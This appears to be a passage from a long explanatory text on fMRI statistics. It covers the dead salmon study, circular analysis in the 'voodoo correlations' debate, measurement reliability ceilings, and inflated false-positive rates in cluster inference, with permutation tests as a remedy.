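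Researchers who skipped the formal correction usually set a p-value cutoff between 0.001 and 0.005 and ignored any group of significant voxels smaller than a fixed size, between 6 and 20 voxels. This is reasonable because real activity tends to cover several neighbouring voxels, but the right minimum size depends on the data. In their commentary, Bennett and colleagues cite two studies that calculated it with the same software, AFNI, to keep the familywise error rate at 5%. One needed groups of at least 10 voxels and the other at least 81. If a laboratory borrowed the figure of 10 from an earlier paper, neither it nor its readers knew what error rate it was getting.

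The commentary also includes a story from Michael Miller, one of the salmon researchers. As a graduate student in the 1990s, Miller compared brain activity during true and false memories and found small differences in the frontal and parietal cortex. Colleagues at a conference told him to correct for multiple comparisons. After he did, none of the differences remained significant, and he never published the study. Another group had run the same kind of experiment with positron emission tomography. Without correcting, they found differences in entirely separate regions and published them in a major journal. According to the commentary, later studies reported various other patterns, nearly all uncorrected and hard to replicate.

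Bennett and colleagues argue that false positives do more damage than missed effects. A later study can find an effect that an earlier one missed, but journals rarely publish failures to find an effect, so a false positive may stand for years. Other researchers disagree. *Type I and Type II error concerns in fMRI research* (2009), for example, gives more weight to missed effects.

The commentary goes further and suggests that some published papers probably contain only false positives. It relies on a review in which 3 of 11 imaging studies had no significant voxels left after familywise correction. This is plausible, but the review does not establish it, because correction also removes real effects that are too weak to detect with the sample size used.

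### The limits of one fish

In 2012 the salmon study won its researchers an Ig Nobel Prize, an award for research that makes people laugh and then think. Some people drew the wrong lesson from the study. Live Science found bloggers who thought the fish was still thinking or had a soul, and Scientific American mentions people who cite the study as proof that fMRI itself is worthless. Bennett told Live Science that he had meant to encourage "the minority of researchers who report uncorrected statistics" to start correcting them. The false activity disappeared from the same scan under correction methods that most published papers already used, so the study is evidence for correcting fMRI statistics.

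The salmon was also a single subject, whereas most fMRI studies test a group. A chance fluctuation in one volunteer will seldom recur at the same spot in the others, but this offers less protection than it seems to, because the group analysis runs its own test at every voxel, and one in a thousand of those tests will still pass a cutoff of 0.001 by chance. Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that their demonstration applied directly only to single-subject analysis. They also pointed out that correction does not prevent circular analysis, the separate mistake of selecting voxels because they show an effect and then measuring that effect in the same data.

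### The missing picture and the second salmon

Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, blame much of the confusion on the salmon paper's only figure, which shows the fish with coloured patches before correction. The paper mentions the blank map after correction only in a sentence of the text. Taylor and colleagues did not test how readers understood the figure, so their explanation is an informed guess, but anyone who saw only the figure would have missed the corrected result.

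A later team wanted to redraw the figure from the original salmon scan, but nobody could find the data, so they scanned another dead salmon. They used a stronger magnet (3 tesla instead of 1.5) and packed the fish in gauze to limit vibration. They then showed it a flashing checkerboard, a standard stimulus for the visual cortex, 20 times for ten seconds each. As in the first scan, patches of apparent activity showed up in the uncorrected results but disappeared after correction for multiple comparisons.

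Taylor and colleagues also drew the map differently this time, fading voxels below the threshold gradually instead of leaving them blank. A voxel whose test statistic is half the threshold, for example, appears at a quarter of full opacity. They coloured the map by the size of the signal change and included the area around the fish. On this map, the salmon is covered in faint blotches that bear no relation to its anatomy and continue outside its body.

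A map that also shows results below the significance threshold remains useful after correction, because some false positives get through. With a familywise error rate of 5%, about one dead fish in twenty would still show a significant patch, and one group of voxels in the second salmon was only slightly too small to survive correction. If it had survived, it would have looked like an isolated response on an ordinary map. With the faint blotches around it visible, a reader could have recognised it as probable noise.

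## Why were reported correlations between brain activity and personality too high?

The dead salmon study showed that an fMRI analysis can show brain activity where there is none. In a second critique, published in 2009, Vul and colleagues argued that many studies had greatly exaggerated how closely people's brain activity was related to their personalities and emotions, even where some relationship probably existed.

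One of their examples was a 2003 study in *Science*, in which Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams scanned 13 people during a game designed to make them feel socially rejected, and later asked how distressed they had been. The correlation between distress and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex was 0.88. A correlation, or r, runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so activity in this one region seemed to account for 77% of the variation in distress. Another study reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and the response of a small region at the back of the brain to angry speech.

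Correlations this high are very rare elsewhere. Yarkoni (2009) notes in *Big Correlations in Little Studies* that systematic reviews of effects in psychology and medicine rarely find any above 0.4.

### The ceiling set by reliability

The numbers were also puzzling because neither brain scans nor questionnaires are very precise. Reliability is how closely a measure agrees with itself when the same people are measured again, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. If people's anxiety scores shift from week to week for no particular reason, no brain scan can predict them perfectly. A standard formula from the theory of psychological testing gives the size of the loss:

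observed r = true r × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Here A and B are the two measures, the true r is the correlation that perfect measurements would show, and the observed r is the correlation researchers should expect to find.

Vul and colleagues put the reliability of personality and emotion questionnaires at 0.8 at best. They had less evidence on the reliability of fMRI. In one study of finger tapping, it ranged from 0 to 0.76 across brain areas, and in another study, the amygdala's response to fearful faces had a reliability of 0.4 to 0.7 over two weeks. They used 0.7 as a generous estimate. Even if the true correlation were a perfect 1, researchers should expect to find a correlation of no more than √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (the paper gives 0.74). A perfect correlation is itself implausible, since it would mean that activity in one region during one task accounted for all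 the differences in anxiety between people.

Later research suggests that even this ceiling was too high. In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) combined 90 experiments in which people did the same task in the scanner more than once. The average reliability was 0.397 where researchers reported every value they calculated, but 0.705 where they reported only values above a cutoff. The higher figure matches what Vul and colleagues assumed, but it is inflated by the same kind of selection they were criticising.

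Elliott and colleagues also examined 11 common tasks in two newer datasets, with 45 and 20 people. In the regions the tasks were meant to activate, reliability ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. An older review, cited in *The YOUth cohort study*, had found an average of 0.50 across 13 studies. Reliability was much lower in a study of children. *Reliability and Stability Challenges in ABCD Task fMRI Data* (Kennedy, Harms and colleagues, 2021) compared two consecutive five-minute runs of the same task in several thousand American children aged nine and ten, and found an average reliability of 0.078.

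Putting these figures into the formula, with 0.8 for the questionnaire and a perfect true correlation, gives the following ceilings:

| Estimate of fMRI reliability | Reliability | Highest correlation to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Vul and colleagues' assumption | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Older review of 13 studies | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Elliott and colleagues, complete reports | 0.397 | 0.56 |
| Elliott and colleagues, 11 common tasks | 0.067–0.485 | 0.23–0.62 |
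| Kennedy and colleagues, children | 0.078 | 0.25 |

The ceiling on the correlation depends heavily on the task. Kennedy and colleagues mention a pain experiment with a reliability of 0.87, which would allow a correlation of 0.83. Their own figure is low partly because each run contained only half of a child's data.

Ordinary activation maps can be right even when the measurements have low reliability. Suppose a task raises the signal in everyone's amygdala by between 0.28% and 0.32%, and each measurement is off by about 0.1 percentage points. A test on 20 people will easily detect the response, because the errors largely cancel in the average. But the errors are much bigger than the differences between people, so a second scan would rank the 20 people quite differently. A researcher could trust the map and still learn nothing about who is more anxious. One news outlet missed this distinction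 and reported that Elliott's team had declared every brain activity study wrong. "They seemed to just totally misunderstand it," Elliott said, as quoted in Askham's *How Scientists Are Tackling Brain Imaging's Replication Problem*.

### The survey

To find out where the high correlations came from, Vul and colleagues searched for fMRI papers on subjects such as jealousy, altruism and grief. They found 55 articles that together reported 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a trait. The methods sections were often too brief to show how the researchers had calculated these correlations, so Vul and colleagues emailed the researchers a short questionnaire. They received answers about 53 of the articles.

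In 28 of the 53, the researchers had followed these steps:

1. At every voxel, calculate the correlation across people between brain activity and the trait.
2. Keep the voxels where the correlation passes a threshold.
3. Report the correlation in those voxels, either for their average activity or for the single best voxel, using the same data.

The third step is bound to give a high number because the second has already removed the low correlations. Vul and colleagues called this the nonindependence error, a form of circular analysis (also known as double dipping). Most of the correlations above their ceiling came from the 28 articles that made this error.

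### How selection makes a correlation out of noise

Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10 people, 10,000 voxels and one personality score per person. All the numbers were random, so the true correlation was zero everywhere. They kept the voxels whose activity correlated positively with the personality score at p < 0.01. If the test was one-sided, meaning it tested only for positive correlations, about 100 of the 10,000 voxels should pass by chance in each experiment.

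The smallest correlation that can pass depends on the number of people, n, and on the t-value that corresponds to the cutoff:

r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

With 10 people and a one-sided cutoff of 0.01, t has to be at least 2.90, which makes the smallest possible correlation 2.90/√(8.41 + 8), or 0.72. All of the roughly 100 voxels must therefore exceed 0.72, and their average is about 0.78. (A two-sided test would let through about 50 positive correlations, each of at least 0.76.)

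Averaging the activity of these voxels before calculating the correlation raises it further. Some of the noise in each selected voxel happens to follow the personality scores. Averaging keeps this noise, because all the selected voxels share it, and mostly cancels the rest. With 100 independent voxels, the correlation between the average and the scores would be about 0.99. Real voxels resemble their neighbours, so less of the noise cancels, but averaging still raises the correlation.

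Many papers also printed a scatterplot, with one dot per person, to show that the result did not depend on a couple of unusual people. But after this kind of selection, the dots line up neatly even when the data are pure noise.

Vul and colleagues applied the same procedure to the stock market. They correlated temperatures on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 stocks and other securities on the New York Stock Exchange over ten trading days in late 2008, then averaged only the correlations that passed a high threshold. The average was −0.87, but there is no reason to expect the pattern to continue beyond those ten days. The days correspond to the people in a brain study, and the securities correspond to the voxels.

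Selection also exaggerates real relationships. If the true correlation is 0.5 throughout a region, noise will raise the measured correlation to 0.75 in some voxels and lower it to 0.25 in others. A threshold of 0.72 keeps only voxels where noise raised the correlation. Readers can't subtract the exaggeration because its size depends on the noise and the true correlation, which they don't know.

Circular analysis can even create an apparent difference between two groups. One study in the survey scanned men and women while they imagined a partner's infidelity. Activity in the insula had a correlation of 0.88 with jealousy in men and −0.03 in women. In part of the temporal lobe, the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had picked the first location because of its correlation in men and the second because of its correlation in women, so only the two figures near zero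 were free of selection. Random data could have produced the same pattern, so these results are not strong evidence that jealousy works differently in the two sexes.

### Why correcting for multiple comparisons is not enough

Correcting for multiple comparisons helps researchers decide whether a correlation exists, but not how strong it is, and a stricter cutoff makes the exaggeration worse. In the simulated experiment, a Bonferroni correction would lower the p-value cutoff to 0.05/10,000, or 0.000005. With only 10 people, a voxel would then need a correlation of at least 0.96 to pass, so a real correlation of 0.5 could appear in the results only if noise had almost doubled it.

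The problem was easy to miss because the papers reported correlations, which almost everyone reads as a measure of how strong an effect is. With 13 people, a correlation of 0.97 is equivalent to a t-value of 13.2, which few readers would interpret that way.

The strength of a correlation also affects what it means. A correlation of 0.96 implies that activity in a brain region accounts for 92% of the variation in anxiety between people, which would be a major discovery with possible medical uses. A correlation of 0.1 implies that it accounts for 1%, and could arise in many uninteresting ways. For example, anxious people may breathe faster or drink more coffee, both of which affect the BOLD signal.

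### Two remedies

The first remedy is to choose the region without using the trait scores. In the rejection study, researchers could ignore the distress scores and select the voxels in each person's anterior cingulate cortex that responded more to rejection than to inclusion. They would then average the activity in those voxels for each person and correlate the averages with distress. A few of the surveyed studies had done this.

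Researchers can also split the data. If each person completes four runs of the task, they can use two runs to find the voxels with the highest correlations and the other two to measure the correlation there. This reduces statistical power less than it might seem, because everyone still contributes to the second measurement. Each person's value is about 1.4 times as noisy, but the researchers need only one test, so they don't have to use the strict threshold of a whole-brain search.

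However, if the 13 volunteers happen to be an unusual group, splitting the runs won't correct for that, because both halves of the data come from the same people. A stricter method is to choose the voxels using data from some people and measure the correlation in others.

*Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* shows how splitting a dataset can expose an unreliable correlation, although the study measured the size of brain areas instead of using fMRI. The researchers searched half of their data and found that the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex was related to how conservative or liberal people were on social issues. They publicly registered this as a prediction before analysing the second half, where they did not find the relationship.

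### The defence

The paper circulated online in early 2009 as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience". *Nature*, *New Scientist*, *Newsweek* and *Scientific American* had all covered it by February, according to the blog post *"Voodoo Correlations" in fMRI* (Neuroskeptic, 2009). *Perspectives on Psychological Science* published the paper that May alongside several commentaries. The commentators accepted that correlations calculated this way come out too high but disagreed about how much this mattered.

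The strongest objection came from Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*. Matthew Lieberman, who had also worked on the rejection study, and his colleagues argued that Vul and colleagues had misunderstood the procedure. In their account, researchers ran one valid test across the whole brain to find where a correlation existed, then reported its value only to describe the result, without claiming to measure the correlation's strength.

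In *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations in fMRI studies of emotion"*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) went back to the original papers to check the argument that the reported numbers were only descriptive. Lieberman and his colleagues had claimed in a 2005 paper that brain activity was a better predictor than a questionnaire of how accurately people sensed their own bodily states, "accounting for nearly five times the variance" (74% against 16%). The 74% came from a circular analysis and the 16% from an ordinary correlation. Another researcher had called similar results "insanely strong" in a university press release. These examples are hard to reconcile with the argument that the numbers were only descriptive, though they don't show that every study made such claims.

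Lieberman and colleagues also disputed the simulation. The surveyed studies had an average of 18 participants, and with that many people, noise alone rarely produces a correlation of 0.8. Vul and colleagues replied that the studies that had reported such correlations averaged 12 people, and none had more than 16. They acknowledged that the all-noise simulation might have led readers to think the whole literature was noise, which they had not meant to suggest.

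The two sides disagreed most about the size of the bias. Lieberman and colleagues estimated the bias at about 0.12, which they considered modest, by comparing the circular correlations in the survey with the independent ones. This comparison is weak because independent correlations can also be too high if researchers publish mainly the significant ones. Reanalysing the same data without circularity gives a better estimate. Vul and colleagues knew of only one such reanalysis, by Poldrack and Mumford, in which a correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56, reducing the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%. One case can't establish a typical figure, and even 0.56 may be too high because the reanalysis split the data by runs.

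Lieberman told The Psychologist that the first version of Vul and colleagues' paper had left out around 50 correlations from the surveyed papers, and that almost all of them "tend to work against their hypotheses". Vul and colleagues corrected the published version but still left out 35 of the correlations, all from one exploratory analysis, disputing their relevance. Even with those 35 included, 66 of the 78 correlations above 0.74 came from circular analyses.

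Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, found a mistake in the argument about the ceiling. The reliability formula applies to the correlation in a whole population, but the correlation in a small sample can be well above or below that value. They calculated that with 25 people the margin of error is roughly 0.4 in either direction, so an observed correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true value of 0.7. Vul and colleagues agreed that they had been too casual in calling high correlations "impossible", but still considered them unlikely. Chance variation also doesn't explain why so many of the high values came from circular analyses.

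Nichols and Poline added that the examples of pure noise were irrelevant to any study that had properly corrected for multiple comparisons, since most or all of its significant voxels would reflect real correlations. This is a good argument that a relationship exists, but it doesn't show that the relationship is as strong as reported. It also doesn't cover a few papers, including the rejection study, that had relied on a misread rule about cluster size that noise could easily satisfy. Nichols and Poline conceded that unclear methods sections were an embarrassment to the field and that researchers should perhaps have labelled these correlations more clearly as selected after the fact.

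Two of the commentaries were by statisticians. Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion"*, described the error as a type of selection bias that was neither new nor unique to fMRI. The reply by Vul and colleagues includes an example from 1950, in which the psychologist Edward Cureton chose test questions by how well they predicted an outcome, then used the same data to measure how well the test worked. The test appeared valid even though the outcome was random, and Cureton dismissed all such results as "Baloney!"

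Lindquist and Gelman, in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*, partly agreed with both sides. They accepted Lieberman and colleagues' argument that most of the studies had run a single valid test, but thought that the correlations reported afterwards would be "radically inflated" and that readers might take them at face value. (Lindquist disclosed that he worked with Wager, one of the defenders.) They proposed analysing all the voxels in one statistical model that pulls each estimate towards the overall average and moves the noisiest estimates the most, so that extreme values based on little data would shrink automatically. They acknowledged that such a model would be difficult to build because neighbouring voxels are not independent.

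By the time the paper was published, "voodoo" had been dropped from the title, which now began "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies", but the main argument was the same. A footnote gives the old title but no reason for the change. Neuroskeptic (2009), in *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, counted the change as a victory for the critics, who had objected to the paper's tone as well as its statistics. Nichols and Poline, for example, complained of "alarmist rhetoric".

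### Small samples

Yarkoni agreed that the correlations were too high but blamed small samples more than circular analysis. In his example, researchers choose ten brain regions in advance, so their analysis is independent in Vul and colleagues' sense. Activity in each region has a true correlation of 0.4 with a trait, and the study has 20 participants. To correct for ten tests, the researchers use a significance cutoff of 0.005.

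Each region then has only a 13% chance of reaching significance, so the study will find one or two of the ten. A correlation must be at least 0.6 to be significant, so every significant result overstates the true value by half or more. The average significant correlation is 0.69. This average rises to 0.73 if the true correlation is 0.3 and the study uses the stricter significance cutoff of 0.001, as whole-brain studies often did.

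Small samples can also make an effect look more localised than it is. Suppose a trait correlates at 0.3 with activity in half of the brain. A study of 20 people will probably detect the correlation in only a couple of small patches, where it will seem very strong. The researchers may then report that they have found the regions responsible for the trait, when the real relationship is weak and widespread.

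Yarkoni supported this with two studies from the same laboratory. The first, with 14 people, found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex during a memory task. The second, with 53 people, found the same relationship, but with a correlation of −0.28. Yarkoni knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more people that had reported a correlation of 0.8 or higher. If such strong relationships existed, large studies should have found them easily.

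Vul and colleagues accepted much of this. In their survey, smaller studies reported higher correlations, whether or not the analysis was circular. They compared circular analysis to the file-drawer problem, in which researchers publish significant results and leave the rest unpublished. A whole-brain search makes the same kind of selection within a single study, from tens of thousands of results.

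The two explanations are compatible, because small samples make correlations vary widely by chance and selection picks out the highest. An independent analysis removes the selection of voxels, but not the tendency to report and publish only significant results. Later reliability figures support Yarkoni on this point, since even the independent correlations in the survey clustered around 0.6, slightly above the ceiling of 0.56 implied by Elliott and colleagues' average.

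Scanning enough participants to fix the problem would have been expensive. Yarkoni calculated that detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% power takes 29 people at a significance cutoff of 0.05 and 60 people at 0.001. Smaller correlations require many more people, and recent results suggest that many correlations are smaller. *Brain activation during social cognition predicts everyday perspective-taking* compared questionnaire responses and test performance with activity in brain regions associated with empathy and understanding other people. Many of the correlations were not significant, and those that were fell between 0.20 and 0.28.

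### Circular analysis in the rest of neuroscience

Vul and colleagues focused on emotion and personality because they first noticed the high correlations there, and they did not claim that the field was worse than others. In a broader survey, *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* had published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%), and another 20 did not give enough information to tell.

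The 42% includes every paper with at least one circular analysis, even if its main conclusion rested on something else. The distortion may also often have been small, so the figure doesn't mean that 42% of the papers were wrong. Kriegeskorte and colleagues ran two demonstrations to see how large the distortion could get.

The first used a classifier, a program that learns to tell which condition a person was in from the pattern of activity across many voxels. People in the scanner looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers trained the classifier on half of the runs and tested it on the other half, as good practice requires. But they had first used all the runs to choose voxels that responded differently between conditions. Guessing would have given 50% accuracy, but the classifier identified both the type of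 object and the type of judgement with more than 90% accuracy, and it did equally well when the researchers replaced the brain data with random numbers.

They then repeated the analysis, choosing the voxels without using the test data. Accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, the classifier could still identify the type of object about 75% of the time, but it could no longer identify the judgement. The circular analysis had exaggerated the result for object type and produced a false one for judgement, and the original accuracy figures gave no way to tell which was real.

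The second demonstration tested whether a proper correction for multiple comparisons prevents the problem. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region by looking for voxels that were more active in A than in D, and applied the correction. They found the right place, but at the edges of the region, voxels were more likely to be selected if noise had raised their response to A. When they then compared A with B in the selected voxels, they found a significant difference in 20 of 100 simulations, although an unbiased test should have produced only about 5, so the comparison was biased even though the correction was valid.

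## Why did standard cluster tests report activity that was not there?

Bennett and colleagues had recommended controlling false positives with one of the corrections already built into the software. In 2016, a third critique showed that the most popular of these corrections, cluster inference, often let through several times as many false positives as it should have. Cluster inference tests whether a group of adjoining voxels is larger than chance would produce.

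### Why researchers test clusters

Researchers usually want to know whether a region of the brain responds, and a region covers many voxels. Suppose 200 adjoining voxels all respond weakly to a task. Perhaps none of them passes the strict cutoff for single voxels, but noise would rarely raise so many neighbours at once. Stelzer and colleagues explain that two neighbouring voxels are less likely than a single voxel to pass a threshold by chance, so the size of a cluster is evidence of activity. In *Cluster-extent based thresholding in fMRI analyses*, Woo, Krishnan and Wager (2014) call thresholding by cluster size the most popular correction for multiple comparisons in brain imaging, and attribute its popularity to its sensitivity to weak and diffuse signals.

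Researchers lose some precision in exchange, because a significant cluster shows only that there is signal somewhere inside it. According to *Statistical inferences under the Null hypothesis*, the same cluster could come from a weak response across the whole area in everybody, or from a strong, narrow response in a slightly different place in each person. Most of the papers reviewed there still gave the coordinates of just one voxel.

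### From a threshold to a p-value

A cluster test has three steps:

1. Apply a cluster-defining threshold to every voxel, usually p < 0.01 or p < 0.001, without correcting for the number of voxels.
2. Join the surviving voxels that touch one another into clusters, and count the voxels in each.
3. Work out how often noise alone would produce a cluster at least that large anywhere in the brain. Call the cluster significant if this probability, its corrected p-value, is below 0.05.

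SPM and FSL carry out the third step with Gaussian random field theory, which Bennett and colleagues had used to correct the salmon's single voxels. The standard formula for a cluster's corrected p-value is:

p = 1 − exp(−E(m) × P(n ≥ k))

P(n ≥ k) = exp(−β × k^(2/3)), where β = [1.33 × E(m) / E(N)]^(2/3)

- k is the number of voxels in the observed cluster.
- n is the size of a single cluster that arises by chance, so P(n ≥ k) is the probability that one such cluster is at least as large as the observed one.
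- E(m) is the number of clusters to expect by chance in the whole brain.
- E(N) is the number of voxels to expect above the threshold by chance, which is the total number of voxels times the cutoff.
- β controls how quickly large clusters become rare. The constant 1.33 makes the average size of a chance cluster equal to E(N)/E(m).

In the first line, E(m) × P(n ≥ k) is the average number of chance clusters that reach size k. If such clusters are rare and independent of one another, the probability of seeing none is exp(−average), so the probability of seeing at least one is 1 − exp(−average).

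E(m) depends on how smooth the map is. Leaving out some terms for the outer surface of the brain, it is:

E(m) = 0.117 × R × (u² − 1) × exp(−u²/2)

Here u is the cluster-defining threshold in standard deviations (2.33 for p = 0.01 and 3.09 for p = 0.001). R is the volume of the brain divided by the cube of the smoothness, a width in millimetres that the software estimates from the data. A smoother map has a smaller R, so noise forms fewer but larger clusters.

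For a hypothetical brain of 60,000 voxels, each 3 millimetres wide, and a smoothness of 9 millimetres, the formulas give these values:

| | Threshold p = 0.01 | Threshold p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Voxels above the threshold by chance, E(N) | 600 | 60 |
| Clusters by chance, E(m) | 77 | 19 |
| Average size of a chance cluster | 7.8 voxels | 3.2 voxels |
| Size needed for a corrected p of 0.05 | 117 voxels | 35 voxels |

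A researcher can therefore choose a loose threshold, which lets more voxels through but requires a larger cluster, or a strict one, which lets fewer through but accepts a smaller cluster. If the theory held exactly, either choice would produce a false positive in 5% of studies.

Flandin and Friston (2017), in *Analysis of family-wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, explain that the theory relies on a conjecture about the size of chance clusters and an approximation for their number. Both formulas become accurate only as the threshold gets high. Friston helped develop the method, and he and Flandin work at University College London, where SPM is developed.

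### Two assumptions that fail

The calculation also requires two assumptions about noise that tests of single voxels do not need. One concerns how similar the noise is in two voxels some distance apart. The theory assumes that their correlation falls off along a bell curve, or Gaussian:

f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²)

where r is the distance between the voxels and b sets the width of the curve. To check this, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, took 1,000 maps of the difference between two random groups of people. They shifted each map by 1 to 20 millimetres and correlated it with the unshifted original. The correlation had a much longer tail than a bell curve.

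Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, who maintain the AFNI package, found that a mixture of two curves usually fits the data well:

h(r) = a × exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a) × exp(−r / c)

The first part is the old bell curve, with a weight of a, and the second is a tail that shrinks slowly at a rate set by c. With invented values of a = 0.6, b = 4 millimetres and c = 12 millimetres, the correlation falls to one half at about 5.4 millimetres. A pure bell curve that reaches one half at the same distance gives similar correlations for close neighbours but much lower ones farther out. At 12 millimetres the mixture gives a correlation of 0.15 and the bell curve 0.03, and at 18 millimetres the figures are 0.09 and 0.0004.

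If the clusters in the table are round, one of 35 voxels is about 12 millimetres across and one of 117 voxels about 18. If the correlation in the noise followed the bell curve, noise at opposite ends of the larger cluster would be practically unrelated, and a chance cluster that wide would almost never occur. Because the correlation has a long tail, such clusters form fairly often. The test is therefore less accurate with a loose threshold, which requires it to predict the largest clusters, where the bell curve is most wrong.

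For each of 198 people, Cox and colleagues calculated the cluster size needed for significance, once with a bell curve and once with the mixture. The mixture's long tail raised the required size considerably at a threshold of p = 0.01, but much less at p = 0.001.

The other assumption, that noise is equally smooth everywhere in the brain, is false. Where noise is smoother than average, chance clusters grow larger than the theory predicts. In the 2015 preprint's map of false clusters, they appeared most often in the posterior cingulate cortex, near the midline at the back of the brain, and least often in the white matter. The net effect of uneven smoothness on the error rate is hard to predict, because rougher areas produce smaller clusters but more of them.

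### Three million analyses of people at rest

Statisticians had mostly checked these methods on simulated scans because real ones were expensive. But programmers choose the shape of simulated noise, so a simulation that assumes a bell curve can't show whether real noise follows one. By the 2010s, laboratories had begun to share their scans, and statisticians could test the methods on real data from a public collection called the 1000 Functional Connectomes Project.

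In *Cluster failure*, Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016) used scans of 499 healthy people from this collection: 198 from Beijing, 198 from Cambridge in Massachusetts and 103 from Oulu in Finland. The volunteers had rested in the scanner, but the researchers invented four task timetables and analysed the scans as if the volunteers had followed them. Two of the tasks alternated activity and rest in equal blocks of 10 or 30 seconds, and the other two consisted of brief events a few seconds apart. Since nobody had performed any task, the scans served as null data, and any significant cluster was a false positive.

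They then drew random groups of 20 or 40 people and ran either a one-sample test of the whole group's response to the pretend task or a two-sample test comparing its two halves. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of package, threshold, smoothing and timetable, about 3 million analyses in all. The familywise error rate, here the share of analyses with at least one significant cluster, should have been 5%, give or take about 1.4 percentage points for chance.

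| Method | Threshold p = 0.01 | Threshold p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| SPM, AFNI and FSL's ordinary regression | Mostly 15–40% | Mostly 5–15% |
| FSL's FLAME1 option | Much lower | Often below 5% |
| Permutation test, two groups | About 5% | About 5% |
| Permutation test, one group | Above 5% in some settings, 40% at worst | Above 5% in some settings |

The ranges in the first row come from Cox and colleagues' summary of the published results. The error rate varied less between the three packages than between the two thresholds. With two groups of ten people from Beijing, 8 millimetres of smoothing and a threshold of p = 0.01, it was 13–20% in SPM, 14–18% in FSL and 23–31% in AFNI, depending on the pretended task.

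Tests of single voxels had error rates at or below 5% in all three packages, and often well below. They were valid, but so strict that few researchers used them.

FSL's FLAME1 has a low error rate in the table partly because of the null data. FLAME1 estimates how much the true response varies between people, and it does not allow a negative estimate. Among people who did no task, the true variation is zero, so any error makes the estimate too large and the results look less significant. In real experiments, people's responses do vary, and when Eklund and colleagues compared random halves of a group that had performed a real task, FLAME1 had about the same error rate as FSL's ordinary regression.

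The 2015 preprint reported a smaller version of the study, and its numbers are easy to confuse with those in the 2016 paper. The preprint covered 1.92 million analyses of scans from 396 people in Beijing and Cambridge, and its highest error rate was 60%. The 2016 paper added scans from Oulu, which produced its maximum of 70%. An earlier study by the same team also reported 70%, but it used 1,484 resting scans to test SPM's analysis of single people, and the errors came from an oversimplified model of noise over time.

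Mehler explains in *Journal Club on "Cluster Failure"* that the 70% figure is a familywise error rate, the chance that a study reports at least one false cluster, and not the share of fMRI findings that are false, as many readers assumed. If false clusters arise independently, a 70% chance of at least one corresponds to an average of about 1.2 per study. In a study that also finds 20 real clusters, about 6% of the reported clusters would then be false, but in a study of an effect that does not exist, all of them would be.

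### The ten-voxel rule

Many of the researchers in Bennett and colleagues' survey had skipped the calculation and relied on a fixed minimum cluster size. The 2015 preprint includes a test of this ad hoc rule with 80,000 further analyses, each comparing two random groups of ten people from Beijing. The threshold was p = 0.001, with a minimum cluster size of 10 voxels, or 80 cubic millimetres. In every package and option except FLAME1, 50–90% of the analyses produced at least one false cluster.

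Cox and colleagues found this unsurprising and pointed out that they had never endorsed the rule. They attribute it to a 2009 paper by William Cunningham and Matthew Lieberman, who recommended a minimum of 10 voxels together with a threshold of p = 0.005. The 10-voxel minimum came from simulations of one experiment with voxels of about 61 cubic millimetres. Ten of those voxels make up more than 600 cubic millimetres, nearly eight times the minimum in Eklund and colleagues' test. The test therefore supports Bennett and colleagues' warning about borrowing a minimum cluster size from an earlier paper, but it is not evidence against the recommendation as Cunningham and Lieberman first made it.

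### The permutation test

A permutation test avoids assumptions about the shape of the noise by using the study's own scans to find out how large chance clusters get. For a study that asks whether one group of people responds to a task, it works like this:

1. Calculate the group's t-value at every voxel, apply the cluster-defining threshold and record the size of each cluster.
2. Choose some of the people at random and reverse the sign of their contrast at every voxel, so that +0.3% becomes −0.3%.
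3. Repeat the group test on the altered data, apply the same threshold and record only the size of the largest cluster.
4. Do steps 2 and 3 thousands of times. AFNI's version uses 10,000 repetitions.
5. For each cluster from step 1, find the share of repetitions in which the largest cluster was at least as big. This is its corrected p-value.

Reversing the signs is valid if the task has no effect, because each person's contrast is then as likely to be positive as negative. With twenty people, there are just over a million combinations of signs. To compare two groups, the researcher instead reassigns people to the groups at random. Both methods keep each person's map whole, so the noise keeps its long tail and uneven smoothness. Recording the largest cluster controls the familywise error rate, since a map contains a false positive only if its largest cluster passes the threshold.

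Flandin and Friston still prefer the standard approach where its assumptions hold. No other test is then more powerful, and it gives the same answer every time, whereas a permutation test's result depends slightly on its random draws. Cox and colleagues doubted that permutation tests could handle complicated experimental designs. *Data and code sharing is the way forward for fMRI*, Eklund and colleagues' 2017 reply to published letters about their study, cites newer work that extends permutation tests to almost any regression with independent errors.

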